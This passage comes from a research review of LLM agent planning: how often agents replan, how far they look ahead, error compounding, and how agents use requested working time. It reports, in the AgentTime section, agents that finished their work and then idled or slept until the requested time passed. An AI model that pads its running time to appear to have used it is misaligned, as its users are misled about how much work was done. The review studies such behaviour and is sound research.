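Models that considered more candidate moves won more often, while looking further ahead made no clear difference once Chen and colleagues controlled for the number of candidates. GPT-OSS-120B also built larger trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. If the same holds for open-ended goals, an agent would gain more by considering another method than by writing more about the ones it has already listed. But the problems with a research method may appear only after several steps, so looking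 ahead could matter more in research than in a game on a small board.

### Comparing repeated runs

Mehta and Datta use the similarity between repeated runs, described earlier, to measure what they call representational commitment. The formula is

$$\mathrm{Sim} = \binom{n}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs, and $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state of run $i$, a list of 8,192 numbers that the model computes at the end of a given step. The cosine is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction. The formula averages it over all pairs of runs (45 pairs when $n$ is 10).

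With Llama 3.1 70B, the number of steps varied less between runs on questions where similarity at the fourth step was higher (a correlation of −0.35). Similarity therefore accounts for about 12 percent of the differences in variability between questions. The researchers searched 55 combinations of step and layer to find this result, which makes a chance finding more likely, but they also found correlations in the same direction in two other models and on another set of questions.

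Most of the link between hidden states and behavior seems to come from runs retrieving similar text. Such runs tended to behave alike (a correlation of −0.63), and once Mehta and Datta accounted for the text, the hidden states no longer predicted behavior. There was also no link on the hard questions (−0.02), where settling too early would probably do the most harm.

Similarity measures stability, not correctness, but the earlier finding that it was about equally high for right and wrong answers is weaker than it appears. That comparison apparently used a strict method of matching answers, which scored about 70 percent of the agent's answers as right. In a later experiment with a more lenient method, the ordinary agent got 92 percent right and was consistently wrong on only 4 of 100 questions. So on many of the 21 questions that the agent seemed to keep getting wrong, it may have given the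 correct answer in different words.

The later experiment tested whether telling an agent to choose a reasoning strategy and not change it would help. At the third step, one version of the agent received this instruction and another received neutral text of the same length.

| Version | Variability in number of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral text | 0.132 | 90.2% |
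| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variability by 28 percent compared with the neutral text and by 15 percent compared with the ordinary agent, but the second reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The instruction didn't improve accuracy, though there was little room for improvement. The neutral text also made the hidden states more similar while the runs became, if anything, more variable, so similarity can rise just because the runs contain the same words.

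### Plans that agents write for themselves

Oota and colleagues found that agents often fail to carry out the plans they declare. Their results also suggest that writing a plan made little difference to whether the agent succeeded. The table compares the same step-by-step agent with and without a plan it wrote itself.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household (ALFWorld) | 44.0% → 48.0% | 53.5% → 54.0% | 11.2% → 15.3% |
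| Bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.4% → 36.0% | 17.9% → 22.3% | 12.7% → 12.6% |
| Web (WebArena) | 45.5% → 47.2% | 33.2% → 33.8% | 31.8% → 30.4% |
| Web (Mind2Web) | 5.8% → 3.8% | 4.2% → 3.6% | 5.1% → 4.3% |

The average change was a gain of less than one percentage point. On the household tasks, a judge model's rating of a plan also had almost no relation to whether the agent succeeded (correlations of at most 0.18).

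The models also showed no reliable ability to match their planning style to the task. When the researchers shuffled each model's chosen styles among the tasks at random, the expected success rate was about the same. Letting a model reason before it chose a style sometimes lowered its success rate. DeepSeek's success rate on household tasks was 72 percent when it chose without reasoning and 66 percent when it reasoned first.

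The figures for how often agents followed their plans are rough, because they come from an automatic check that agreed only weakly with two human annotators (kappa of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The annotators agreed with each other about as little (0.35), so people also find it hard to say whether an agent followed its plan.

The check also failed a whole plan if one step was missing, which penalises long plans. An agent with an 85 percent chance of carrying out each step will complete 44 percent of five-step plans but only 32 percent of seven-step plans. Part of the drop with length therefore comes from having more steps to miss, although the drop on household tasks was steeper than in this example.

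Plans can have more influence on what an agent does if the agent is regularly reminded of them. Liu and colleagues found that coding agents departed less from a plan and succeeded more often when they were periodically reminded of it. But the agents in that study were given their plans rather than writing their own.

### What the length of reasoning can reveal

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models working on hard mathematics and science questions often dropped a promising idea before following it through, a problem the paper called underthinking. Wrong answers used more than three times as many tokens as correct ones and switched between ideas about five times as often, so a long piece of reasoning can still contain too little thought about each idea.

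Their evidence that the dropped ideas were good is uncertain. They report that over 70 percent of wrong answers contained at least one correct idea, according to two judge models that had been given the right answer. But in a test on 90 examples, the judges accepted 18 percent of the incorrect ideas. If such errors were independent, the judges would have an 87 percent chance of accepting at least one idea in a response with ten wrong ones.

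Wang and colleagues provide better evidence from an intervention that kept models on each idea for longer. They made words such as "alternatively" less likely during an idea's first 600 tokens. On a set of 30 competition problems, this raised QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy from 38.3 to 44.1 percent, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 73.8 to 74.8 percent. The intervention helped these models somewhat, but it would harm an agent that already settles too early.

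Later studies also suggest that long reasoning is a sign of difficulty. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b wrote an average of 688 tokens when it seriously considered another answer and 306 when it went straight to its final one. In the grid study, the agent reached its decision a median of 32 percent of the way through the shortest quarter of its reasoning traces and 60 percent of the way through the longest quarter. An agent that reasons for longer may have taken longer to decide, so its extra tokens aren't necessarily wasted.

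The length of an agent's reasoning alone doesn't show when it settled on a choice, whether the later reasoning could have changed that choice, or whether the choice was good. None of the experiments that cut off a model's reasoning and forced an answer used a leading closed model, whose private reasoning outsiders can't interrupt in this way.

The experiments that forced an answer also used single moves or exam questions, which take a model seconds or minutes. The closest parallel in a long project is the personas agent, which stopped exploring after five hours and then worked for over a hundred more. But it spent much of that time running experiments and writing its paper, so the length of the run doesn't show that it planned too much.

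## What happens when the amount of planning is changed, on short and long tasks

Much of the evidence so far compares agents that happened to plan more or less than others, so long planning may only be a symptom of a weak model or a hard task. A few teams have instead kept the model the same and changed how often it writes a plan, how far ahead it looks before choosing, or whether it spends extra tokens on thinking or on acting. Their results suggest that an agent can plan too often and still not look far enough ahead.

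### Planning never, sometimes or at every step

Paglieri and colleagues, whose planning-advantage formula describes when a new plan is worth making, also varied how often an agent plans. They tested Llama-3.3-70B, without further training, in two environments. The first is a graph search, in which the agent moves between connected points to reach a target but sees only the points near it and often runs into dead ends. The second is Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft, in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures. One version of the agent never planned and wrote only its next action. Others wrote a plan at every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on. Each version played 100 games in each environment.

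Agents that planned at intermediate intervals did best in both environments. The table gives the results for Crafter.

| How often the agent planned | Reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every fourth step | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every fourth step raised the reward by about a tenth but used 20 times as many tokens as never planning. Whether that is over-planning depends on the price of the tokens. Planning at every step is more clearly over-planning, because it used more than three times as many tokens as planning every fourth step and lost most of the improvement.

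The graph search suggests why. The researchers counted how often the agent returned to where it had been two steps earlier. Agents that planned at every step did this most, and they reached the target less often than agents that planned at moderate intervals. They seem to have kept changing their plans. Agents that never planned also backtracked often, so a plan seems to reduce backtracking as long as the agent keeps it for a few steps. But constant planning also fills the agent's context with text, which the researchers acknowledge may distract the model from what matters.

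The agent that never planned couldn't write anything before acting, so its lower reward may come from the lack of written reasoning rather than the lack of a plan. The comparison between planning every fourth step and planning at every step is fairer, since both agents could reason in writing.

The best interval between plans also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B did much worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the graph search when it never planned or planned about once, at the start, perhaps because the search was too easy to need a plan. Constant planning hurt Gemini in Crafter, but some of the apparent harm came from the format, as with o1's function calling, because Gemini confused the tag that marks a plan with the tags it had learned to use for its own thinking.

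### Training an agent to decide when to plan

If no fixed planning interval suits every model and task, the agent could decide when to plan. Paglieri and colleagues first tried prompts such as "plan only when necessary", but the models often planned at every step or not at all. The instruction doesn't define when a plan is necessary, so a model has to estimate at each step whether a new plan would be better than its current one. A prompt gives it no experience of how much its earlier plans helped.

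The researchers therefore trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The examples came from 1,024 games of Crafter played by Llama-3.3-70B. The interval between its plans varied from game to game, from 2 to 12 steps, and the researchers used 16 prompts that asked for different kinds of plan. The small model learned to reproduce both the plans and the actions, and its examples included many steps with a new plan and many without one. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the small model played the game itself and training strengthened whatever behaviour earned more reward. Replanning at bad moments would tend to earn less reward, so the model could learn to avoid it.

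For comparison, another version of the small model learned from the same games with the plans removed.

| Training | Reward without planning | Reward when the agent decides when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

Without the imitation stage, the agent that could plan did worse than the one that couldn't. It also wrote 10,819 tokens, compared with 1,714 for the agent that went through both stages. Rewards alone evidently weren't enough to teach this model to plan well. With both stages, the agent gradually planned less often and wrote shorter plans, and its reward rose.

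The final agent slightly outscored the much larger Llama-3.3-70B planning at its best interval, and used 85 percent fewer tokens. But only the small model had trained on Crafter, so this is weak evidence on whether good timing can make up for a smaller model. The comparison between 0.387 and 0.298 is more informative, but about two thirds of that gap already existed after the imitation stage, where only one of the two agents learned from the large model's written plans. Learning from plans may therefore explain more of the gain than learning when to plan. A trained agent that had to plan every fourth step would have separated the two effects, but the comparison didn't include one.

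The same agent also shows that the quality of plans can matter more than their timing. When people wrote the plans, it collected a diamond and completed the game after about 20 attempts, which no agent managed alone, so it could carry out better plans than it could write. By another model's assessment, it completed only 20 percent of its own plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41 percent for a good reason, such as a new threat. It neither finished the remaining 39 percent nor had a good reason to replace them.

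In a further experiment, the researchers deducted reward for every token of planning. The agent planned less and wrote shorter plans, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that an agent with enough practice no longer needs to write its plans down. If so, an agent that writes few plans in a familiar environment isn't necessarily planning too little.

### A first step that closes off the right path

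An agent can replan often without considering where its next step will lead. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the model and scaffold fixed and varied how far the agent looked ahead. The agent answered questions by following links through a knowledge graph, a network of facts where a film might link to its director and the director to a birthplace. Every question came with a part of the graph that contained a path to the answer, so no failure was due to missing information.

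The simplest method, single-step choice, follows whichever link looks best. Beam search keeps the eight best partial paths, but it still ranks them by how good each link looked when the agent chose it. Lookahead simulates two steps along each option before choosing. The team's own method, FLARE, runs 16 simulations of up to three steps, has a model compare where they lead, and uses the results to choose the next step. After taking that step, it plans again.

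The researchers prove with a two-option example that single-step choice can fail badly. Option A looks better than option B, with a score of 0.9 against 0.6, but A leads to a place where the agent can't earn any points. B also earns nothing at first, but the next step earns 10 points.

An agent that follows the scores picks A and ends with nothing. Better reasoning later can't help, because the agent can't get back from A to B. An agent that simulates one step beyond each option finds 0 points after A and 10 after B, so it picks B. The 10 could be any number, so the first agent's potential loss has no limit. Beam search doesn't solve the problem either. If eight wrong options look better than B, they fill the beam, and the agent discards B before finding out where it leads.

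Lookahead fails in the same way if the reward lies just beyond the point where the simulation stops. For an agent that looks $k$ steps ahead in a task of $H$ steps, the researchers construct environments in which it loses at least

$$R_{max} \cdot \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

Here $R_{max}$ is the largest reward for a single step, and the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 13 steps, an agent that looks two steps ahead can lose four such rewards, and one that looks five steps ahead can lose two. In a task of 25 steps, the agent that looks two steps ahead can lose eight. These are worst cases designed to defeat the agent, but they show why planning far enough ahead for a short task may not be enough for a long one.

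In the experiments, accuracy fell as questions required more steps, fastest with single-step choice and more slowly with lookahead. Some links were "traps", which look attractive at the first step but lead somewhere much worse than an available alternative. The accuracy figures below are averages over four models and two scaffolds on ComplexWebQuestions, whose questions typically take two to four steps. The other columns combine three sets of questions.

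| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Recovered after the first error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

When the researchers forced the agent to take a correct first step, all the methods did about equally well. This is good evidence that most of the difference between them came from the first choice and not from later steps. Every method failed when the researchers forced the agent into a trap, but this is less informative because a link counted as a trap only if it put the answer out of reach or much further away.

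These results are a clear case of early commitment, since the researchers knew that a better option existed and that a little more planning would have found it. But the tasks were short, and the averages don't show that FLARE helps much more when paths are longer. Its advantage over single-step choice was 11.7 percentage points on WebQSP, where most questions take only one or two steps, and 12.0 points on ComplexWebQuestions, which has longer paths.

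The paper's broader claim, that reasoning isn't planning, is also less well supported than its experimental result. The proofs treat step-by-step reasoning as choosing each step by its immediate score, and the main tests used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which had no special training for long reasoning. A reasoning model can write out the consequences of an option before it chooses, though it may not use them. The models that Chen and colleagues tested on four-in-a-row wrote out later moves but seemed to give them little weight.

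### When frequent replanning does no harm

FLARE makes a new plan at every step, the practice that hurt the agents in Crafter. Wang and colleagues compared it on simulated household tasks with a similar search that committed to a whole plan at once. FLARE solved 77.8 percent of the tasks, and the other search solved 73.5 percent. The difference is about nine tasks out of 200 and could be chance, but constant replanning did no visible harm here.

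The reason may be that frequent replanning does the most harm when the plans are poor, as in the cost formula Paglieri and colleagues use. In Crafter, the model wrote each new plan without testing it, so successive plans could differ for no good reason. FLARE bases each plan on simulated outcomes, so its plan can change because the simulations favour a different option. Anyone who counts an agent's plan changes should therefore also check what prompted each one.

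### Thinking for longer or taking more actions

An agent can look ahead only if it can predict what its actions will do, and on an unfamiliar website it usually has to click to find out. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent should use extra tokens to think more before each action or to take more actions. The experiment ran Gemma 3 12B on 62 tasks from WebArena, which has working copies of sites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The agent could take up to 30 steps, although most tasks need only about six.

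A little reasoning helped a lot. The agent succeeded 14.8 percent of the time when it only wrote actions and 23.8 percent when it reasoned before each one. The team then tried several ways to spend more tokens:

- They told the agent to wait and think again before an action, up to four times.
- They sampled up to seven candidate actions at each step and took the most common one.
- They let the agent work normally, but told it to reconsider when it declared the task finished, after which it could continue acting.

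Reconsidering at the end raised success to at least 28 percent. The other two methods each gained less than 3 points with a similar number of tokens. Thinking again before a step changed the action only 15 percent of the time, and the changes mostly reordered the parts of the task. The researchers' explanation is that another action can bring in new information, while more thinking only reorganises information the agent already has.

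The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The improvement from 23.8 to 28 percent amounts to about three of the 62 tasks. The successful prompt also told the agent to "pause and think again", so it encouraged more thinking as well as more action. It may have helped mainly by keeping the agent from stopping early. In one case, the agent found the page with the right address and declared itself finished, then realised that the task was to change the address. Asking the agent to reconsider too many times made the results worse, because it began to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

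The team's training experiments, which used reinforcement learning on the same model with different limits on the number of steps, are more convincing. On WebVoyager, which has 427 tasks on real websites, the untrained model succeeded 55.8 percent of the time. Training with a fixed limit of 10 steps raised this to 59.1 percent, but a fixed limit of 30 lowered it to 45.2 percent. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 during training gave the best result, 64.8 percent. A rising limit was also best on the full WebArena, where it reached 26.1 percent, compared with 23.8 for the limit of 10 and 19.0 for the limit of 30.

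Agents trained with a short step limit learned to finish in fewer and fewer steps. Agents given a long limit from the start ended up clicking aimlessly, probably because training rewarded every action in a successful run, including the useless ones. When the limit rose during training, the agent could learn direct routes first and exploration later. Early in training, an agent that needed a recipe with a certain rating kept returning to the first one it had found. Later it learned to go back to the list and try others instead of committing early, at least on this kind of task.

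As this agent took more steps, it wrote less reasoning before each one. Since exploration counts as planning, it may still have been planning more.

More exploration did not always help. On GitHub, the agent with the rising limit succeeded 45.2 percent of the time, compared with 70.9 percent for the agent with the limit of 10. Shen and colleagues found that their agent sometimes left a site to use a search engine when the site's own filters would have been enough. The model already had good knowledge of GitHub, so exploring it added little.

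### Expensive planning with little benefit

An agent also has to use its actions to learn something. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) found that agents often don't. Its 50 tasks included delivering packages by truck and aeroplane and assigning patients to hospital beds. The models read each task in ordinary language, and a program checked every action against a formal description hidden from them. In one part of the test, a model had to write the whole plan in advance, and in another it worked as an agent that could look up the current situation and take one action at a time.

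The table gives the average success of four models on the 40 solvable tasks, and the tokens each method used compared with asking directly for a plan.

| Method | Tokens, compared with a direct request | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a plan | 1 | 35.0% |
| Subgoals first, then a plan | 2 | 45.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then a plan | 3 | 47.5% |
| Draft, self-criticism and revision | 5 | 34.4% |
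| Search over partial plans (Tree of Thoughts) | 22 | 27.5% |
| Agent that acts step by step (ReAct) | 17 | 23.1% |
| The same agent with a critic | 30 | 19.4% |

The researchers conclude that the most expensive strategies use up to 20 to 30 times as many tokens without raising average success. Tree of Thoughts cost only about 17 times as much money as a direct request, because a larger share of its tokens were input tokens, which are cheaper.

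Forms of planning that used less compute did better. Subgoals and step-by-step reasoning raised the average by 10 points or more, although neither helped Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. With only 40 tasks, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more for a single model, and none of the gains was that large.

Tree of Thoughts probably did badly because its search relied on the model's own ratings of partial plans. It used a form of beam search, generating several continuations of each partial plan, having the model rate them from 0 to 10, and keeping the best two. Most of the extra tokens went to more of this unreliable judgement. The search never checked whether the actions were possible, and under every method that wrote a plan in advance, about half or more of the plans contained an impossible action.

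The models did worse acting step by step as agents than planning in advance. GPT-4o solved 77.5 percent of the tasks with its best method of planning in advance, but at most 40 percent as an agent. The agent could have written a full plan first and carried it out within its call limit, so nothing in the environment forced it to do worse. The instructions also advised agents to check the current situation before acting, but agents did so before only 7.3 percent of their actions. An impossible action ended the run at once, and about two thirds of runs on solvable tasks ended that way.

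This qualifies the case for acting over thinking. On a website, a wrong click usually sets the agent back only a step or two, and the next page gives it new information. In this test, a wrong action ended the run and a successful one returned only an acknowledgement, so the agent needed to look before acting.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used older models without reasoning training (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite) because the planning methods they tested date from the same period. The results are therefore weak evidence about current agents, but they show that a planning method that uses many more tokens doesn't necessarily produce better plans.

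### Small errors that look like bad planning

An agent with a perfect plan can still fail on a long task. If it carries out each step correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, and can't repair a mistake, its chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$.

| Steps | 95% accuracy per step | 99% accuracy per step | 99.9% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
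| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | almost 0% | 0.7% | 61% |

Someone who saw an agent succeed on 90 percent of short tasks and 37 percent of long ones might conclude that it can't plan far ahead. In this example, the plan is equally good at every length. The length at which the agent succeeds with probability $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

By this calculation, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task, so cutting the error rate tenfold lets it handle tasks about ten times as long.

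*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested execution alone by giving models the plan and all the information they needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired common words with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had fewer than half of its runs still fully correct by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The error rate therefore rose during the runs, so $p^n$, where $p$ is the first-turn accuracy and $n$ is the number of turns, would have overestimated the share of fully correct runs.

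To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mix of correct and wrong ones. The more wrong answers a model's history contained, the more mistakes it made at turn 100. Larger models handled a long history better, but errors in it still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that could think before answering were not affected this way, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

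Reasoning at each step can thus prevent mistakes in execution even when the agent has no choice of strategy. Cutting an agent's reasoning to stop it from over-planning may make its execution worse. The agent would then fail more often on long tasks, which could look like a lack of planning.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If its error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake per 10,000 steps. These were the leading models of 2025, so such simple steps are unlikely to limit current agents. Steps in real work are harder and more varied, and the researchers caution that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long projects.

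The number of steps is also a poor measure of difficulty. In the test by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, package-delivery tasks needed 9 to 63 actions and block-stacking puzzles needed 4 to 14. The models solved 30.2 percent of each type when they planned in advance, and one combination of model and method solved every delivery task. Long delivery plans repeat the same few moves, while a short block-stacking plan can require the agent to undo one part of the goal to reach another. A drop in success on longer tasks can therefore come from more steps, harder steps or worse choices.

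The formula also assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. If an agent gets 99 percent of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, 99.9 percent of its steps end up correct. Its success rate rises from 90 to 99 percent on a ten-step task, and from 37 to 90 percent on a 100-step task. Checking that seems excessive on a short task may therefore be worthwhile on a long one.

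### Which results apply to open-ended goals

In nearly all of these experiments, a program could check whether the agent had succeeded, and in several, the researchers also knew the best path. With an open-ended goal, neither the agent nor the observer has this information, and some of the results depend on it more than others.

The best planning frequency in Crafter probably doesn't carry over to research tasks. A creature can appear at any moment in the game, so plans become outdated within a few steps. A research strategy can last for days, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied hardly ever reconsidered theirs, so advice to replan less often would have been wrong for them. The idea behind the Crafter result, that replanning without new information mostly adds instability, is more likely to hold in general.

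Lookahead is harder to transfer to research. FLARE can simulate an action because the links in a knowledge graph are known and fixed, but nobody can simulate the result of a research project this way. The closest substitute is to try each approach on a small scale, as the TabPFN agent did in its quick tests, but such trials can be badly misleading.

The advantage of acting over further thinking should carry over best to open-ended goals, where an agent usually lacks information that it can get only by trying things. But an agent given extra time may not try anything new. The TabPFN agent, for example, tested no new approaches in the extra time it got from the exploration gate.

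Compounding errors are a less likely explanation for what happened in those research projects, since the agents could rerun an experiment after a mistake. But a mistake they didn't notice could still mislead them. Suppose a trial of a good method takes 20 steps, and the agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time. If any mistake makes the method appear to fail, and the agent drops a method after one failed trial, it will drop this good method about 18 percent of the time. To an observer, this would look like early commitment, even though a mistake in the trial caused it.

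## How agents use the time they are given

An agent that has lost track of time can look as if it plans badly. It has good reason to settle for the first approach that works if it wrongly believes its budget is almost gone, or to keep exploring if it wrongly believes plenty remains. The research agents that left more than half of their model budgets unspent could check the time and their spending at any point, but being able to check doesn't guarantee that an agent will pace its work accordingly.

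### Working for as long as someone asks

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this with 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to training a language model. They removed the original time limits and had each agent do each task three times from scratch, asking it to work for a different length of time in each run. The three requested times usually differed by factors of four, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest in the study was 60 hours. They didn't cut off runs at the requested time or restart agents that stopped early. The agents could check a clock, and a hidden timer recorded how long they took.

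| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the request | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Stopped earlier than that | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Ran later than that | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Within-task slope | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

When GPT-6 Astra missed its allotted time, it usually ran slightly over. Fable 5.1 ran over on 79 percent of the shortest requests, but on the longest ones it typically stopped after using about 30 percent of the allotted time.

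The within-task slope measures how strongly an agent's running time responds to the request when the task stays the same. If $D$ is the requested duration and $T$ is the running time, the slope is $b$ in

$$\log T = a + b \log D$$

where $a$ differs from task to task. An agent with a slope of 1 runs twice as long when the request doubles, and an agent with a slope of 0 ignores the request. Asking for 16 times more time multiplies the running time by $16^b$. For Fable 5.1 that is $16^{0.24}$, or about 1.9, so if it ran for 10 minutes when asked for 5, it would run for about 19 when asked for 80. The same calculation gives 5.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.1 for GPT-6 Astra.

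A single slope calculated across all tasks would have hidden most of this, because the longer requests went to harder tasks, which take longer regardless of the time requested. Fable's slope calculated this way is 0.59, which makes it look as if longer requests raise its running time about fivefold.

Fable adjusted its running time to the time requested much more on open-ended tasks. On the five benchmarks where an agent can always optimise or build more, which contribute 31 of the 222 tasks, the log-log slope of time used against time requested was 0.77. On the other 13 benchmarks, it was 0.16. At these slopes, if Fable were asked to work 16 times longer, it would run about 8.5 times longer on the first group and 1.6 times longer on the second. It seems to stop when a closed task is finished, which is often sensible, and to follow the requested time more closely when a task has no clear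 end.

Even so, an agent with a high slope may leave much of the available time unused. On one optimisation task, Fable worked for 3.6 minutes when asked for 10, 12 minutes when asked for 40, and 61 minutes when asked for 150. Its running time rose roughly in proportion to the time requested, but never exceeded 41 percent of it.

The model mattered more than the scaffold. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code on 34 tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes. Switching scaffolds changed each model's slope by about 0.15, while the gap between the two models' slopes stayed at about 0.7.

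Some of Fable's overruns happened because it checked the clock late. It did most of its thinking before it first checked, then counted the requested time from that point. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question in Codex, it thought for ten minutes before checking the time and starting to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. Those ten minutes are weak evidence of over-planning, because the question was one of the hardest in the sample and an agent that doesn't know its time is up can't judge whether thinking longer is worth the delay.

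These results apply to agents asked to work for a full period, not to agents given a deadline. An agent that finishes before a deadline has not disobeyed its instructions, so leaving time unused is a fault only if useful work remained.

### On time without working

Finishing on time also doesn't show that an agent used the time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs in which GPT-6 Astra finished an agentic task on time. In 11 of them the agent was still working near the end, meaning the result changed in the last fifth of the run or a necessary job was still running. In 24 it rechecked earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then explicitly slept until the time was up. Across a larger set of 158 runs that included ordinary questions, it slept in 9 percent and rechecked in 47 percent.

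Rechecking can be useful, so only sleeping is clearly idle. But an agent that sleeps may have done the same amount of planning as one that quits. Fable was asked to spend 75 seconds on one science question. It had its answer after about 20 seconds, then kept checking the clock until the time had passed. If it had stopped at 20 seconds, it would have left about 55 seconds unused and given an equally good answer.

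Unused time therefore can't stand in for too little planning, and an agent that uses every minute may have spent most of them waiting.

### Whether more time improves the result

In the AgentTime runs, the longest time people asked for was typically 16 times the shortest. The score was the same at both for nearly two thirds of tasks and was higher with the longest time for only 23 to 25 percent, depending on the model.

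Chance explains some of those rises, because each agent ran each task only once per request. GPT-6 Astra's score rose on 23 percent of tasks and stayed the same on 64 percent, so it presumably fell on the other 13 percent. If chance lowers scores as often as it raises them, the extra time accounts for a higher score on only about one task in ten.

This is an experiment, since the researchers gave each agent the same task and varied how long they asked it to work. But the amount of useful work didn't necessarily vary with the request. Fable ran less than twice as long on the longest request as on the shortest, so its scores provide little evidence about the value of 16 times more work. GPT-6 Astra ran about 12 times longer, but it may have spent much of that time idle or rechecking its work.

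Many of the tasks also left little room for improvement. Of the 222 tasks, 52 were multiple-choice questions, and GPT-6 Astra got 96 percent right on the larger of the two sets. When a task did need the time, stopping early lowered scores sharply. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36 percent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 percent when asked to work for an hour.

### More hours for the same research approach

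A research task should leave more room for improvement. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) includes five such tasks, based on prominent machine-learning papers published in 2025. For each task, the agent received the paper's data, code and baseline methods, but not its new method, and had to beat the baselines. An agent running GPT-5 had 12 hours and $10 per attempt, and it beat the strongest baseline in one of 15 attempts.

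Results improved mostly in the first part of a run and flattened after about nine hours. This plateau alone doesn't show that more time is useless, because an agent may run out of easy improvements before it finds a harder one. To test this, the researchers resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10. The results didn't improve, and the agents spent much of the extra time on retries.

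Extending a run is better evidence than a flattening curve, but this test covered only five runs. They were the best runs, so they had the least room to improve, and one had already beaten the published method. The agent also returned to an approach it had already chosen, so the test did not measure whether more time to explore before choosing would have helped.

These agents do seem to have settled early. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs of a task about teaching a model new skills without losing old ones, and every run used a variation of the same approach. The agents gave their methods different names, but all of them added a small set of trainable weights and penalised changes to the parameters that mattered for earlier skills. The paper suggests that the baseline code often steered the agents towards a single approach.

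This bears on the disagreement about whether research agents get locked into their approaches or lack ideas. Lock-in can't explain why separate runs began with the same idea, because a new run has no earlier approach to stick to. It could still explain why an agent then kept to that idea.

In another test, the agent failed to beat the baselines even when the researchers gave it a short description of the published method, so better ideas alone would not have been enough. On a task about processing text from materials science, the agent reached 83 percent of the published score with the description, compared with 49 percent in the best run without it. On a reinforcement-learning task, the agent described the method correctly, but the part of its program that should have generated training data never produced any, and the agent scored less than 2 percent of the published result.

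Agents lost some time by misjudging whether jobs were still running, which was neither planning nor useful execution. In a run with Claude Code, a training log stopped updating at 12:57 p.m. The agent checked it six times between 8:46 and 10:13 that evening and noted that the timestamp was stuck. It guessed that the output was buffered and kept waiting, but the training had crashed. Another agent made the opposite mistake when it saw empty logs and cancelled three jobs after 52 minutes.

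Such problems also make one of the paper's correlations hard to interpret. Runs with more tool calls per token tended to do worse ($r = -0.47$), which accounts for about 22 percent of the variation in results. But an agent whose program has stalled will also make many short calls to check on it. One agent sent more than 55 messages to monitor a job that had stopped making progress. Those calls resulted from the failure, and the correlation can't separate them from calls that caused one, so it doesn't establish that agents should think more between actions.

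### Letting agents choose when to stop

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) controlled the length of the run more directly. Agents had to work out hidden rules in three games. In the first, letters on a grid changed the agent's score or energy. In the second, a chain of five rules transformed sequences of letters. In the third, the agent bred imaginary organisms to learn how they inherited traits. Five models played in two settings, one with a fixed number of steps and one where they could submit an answer at any time.

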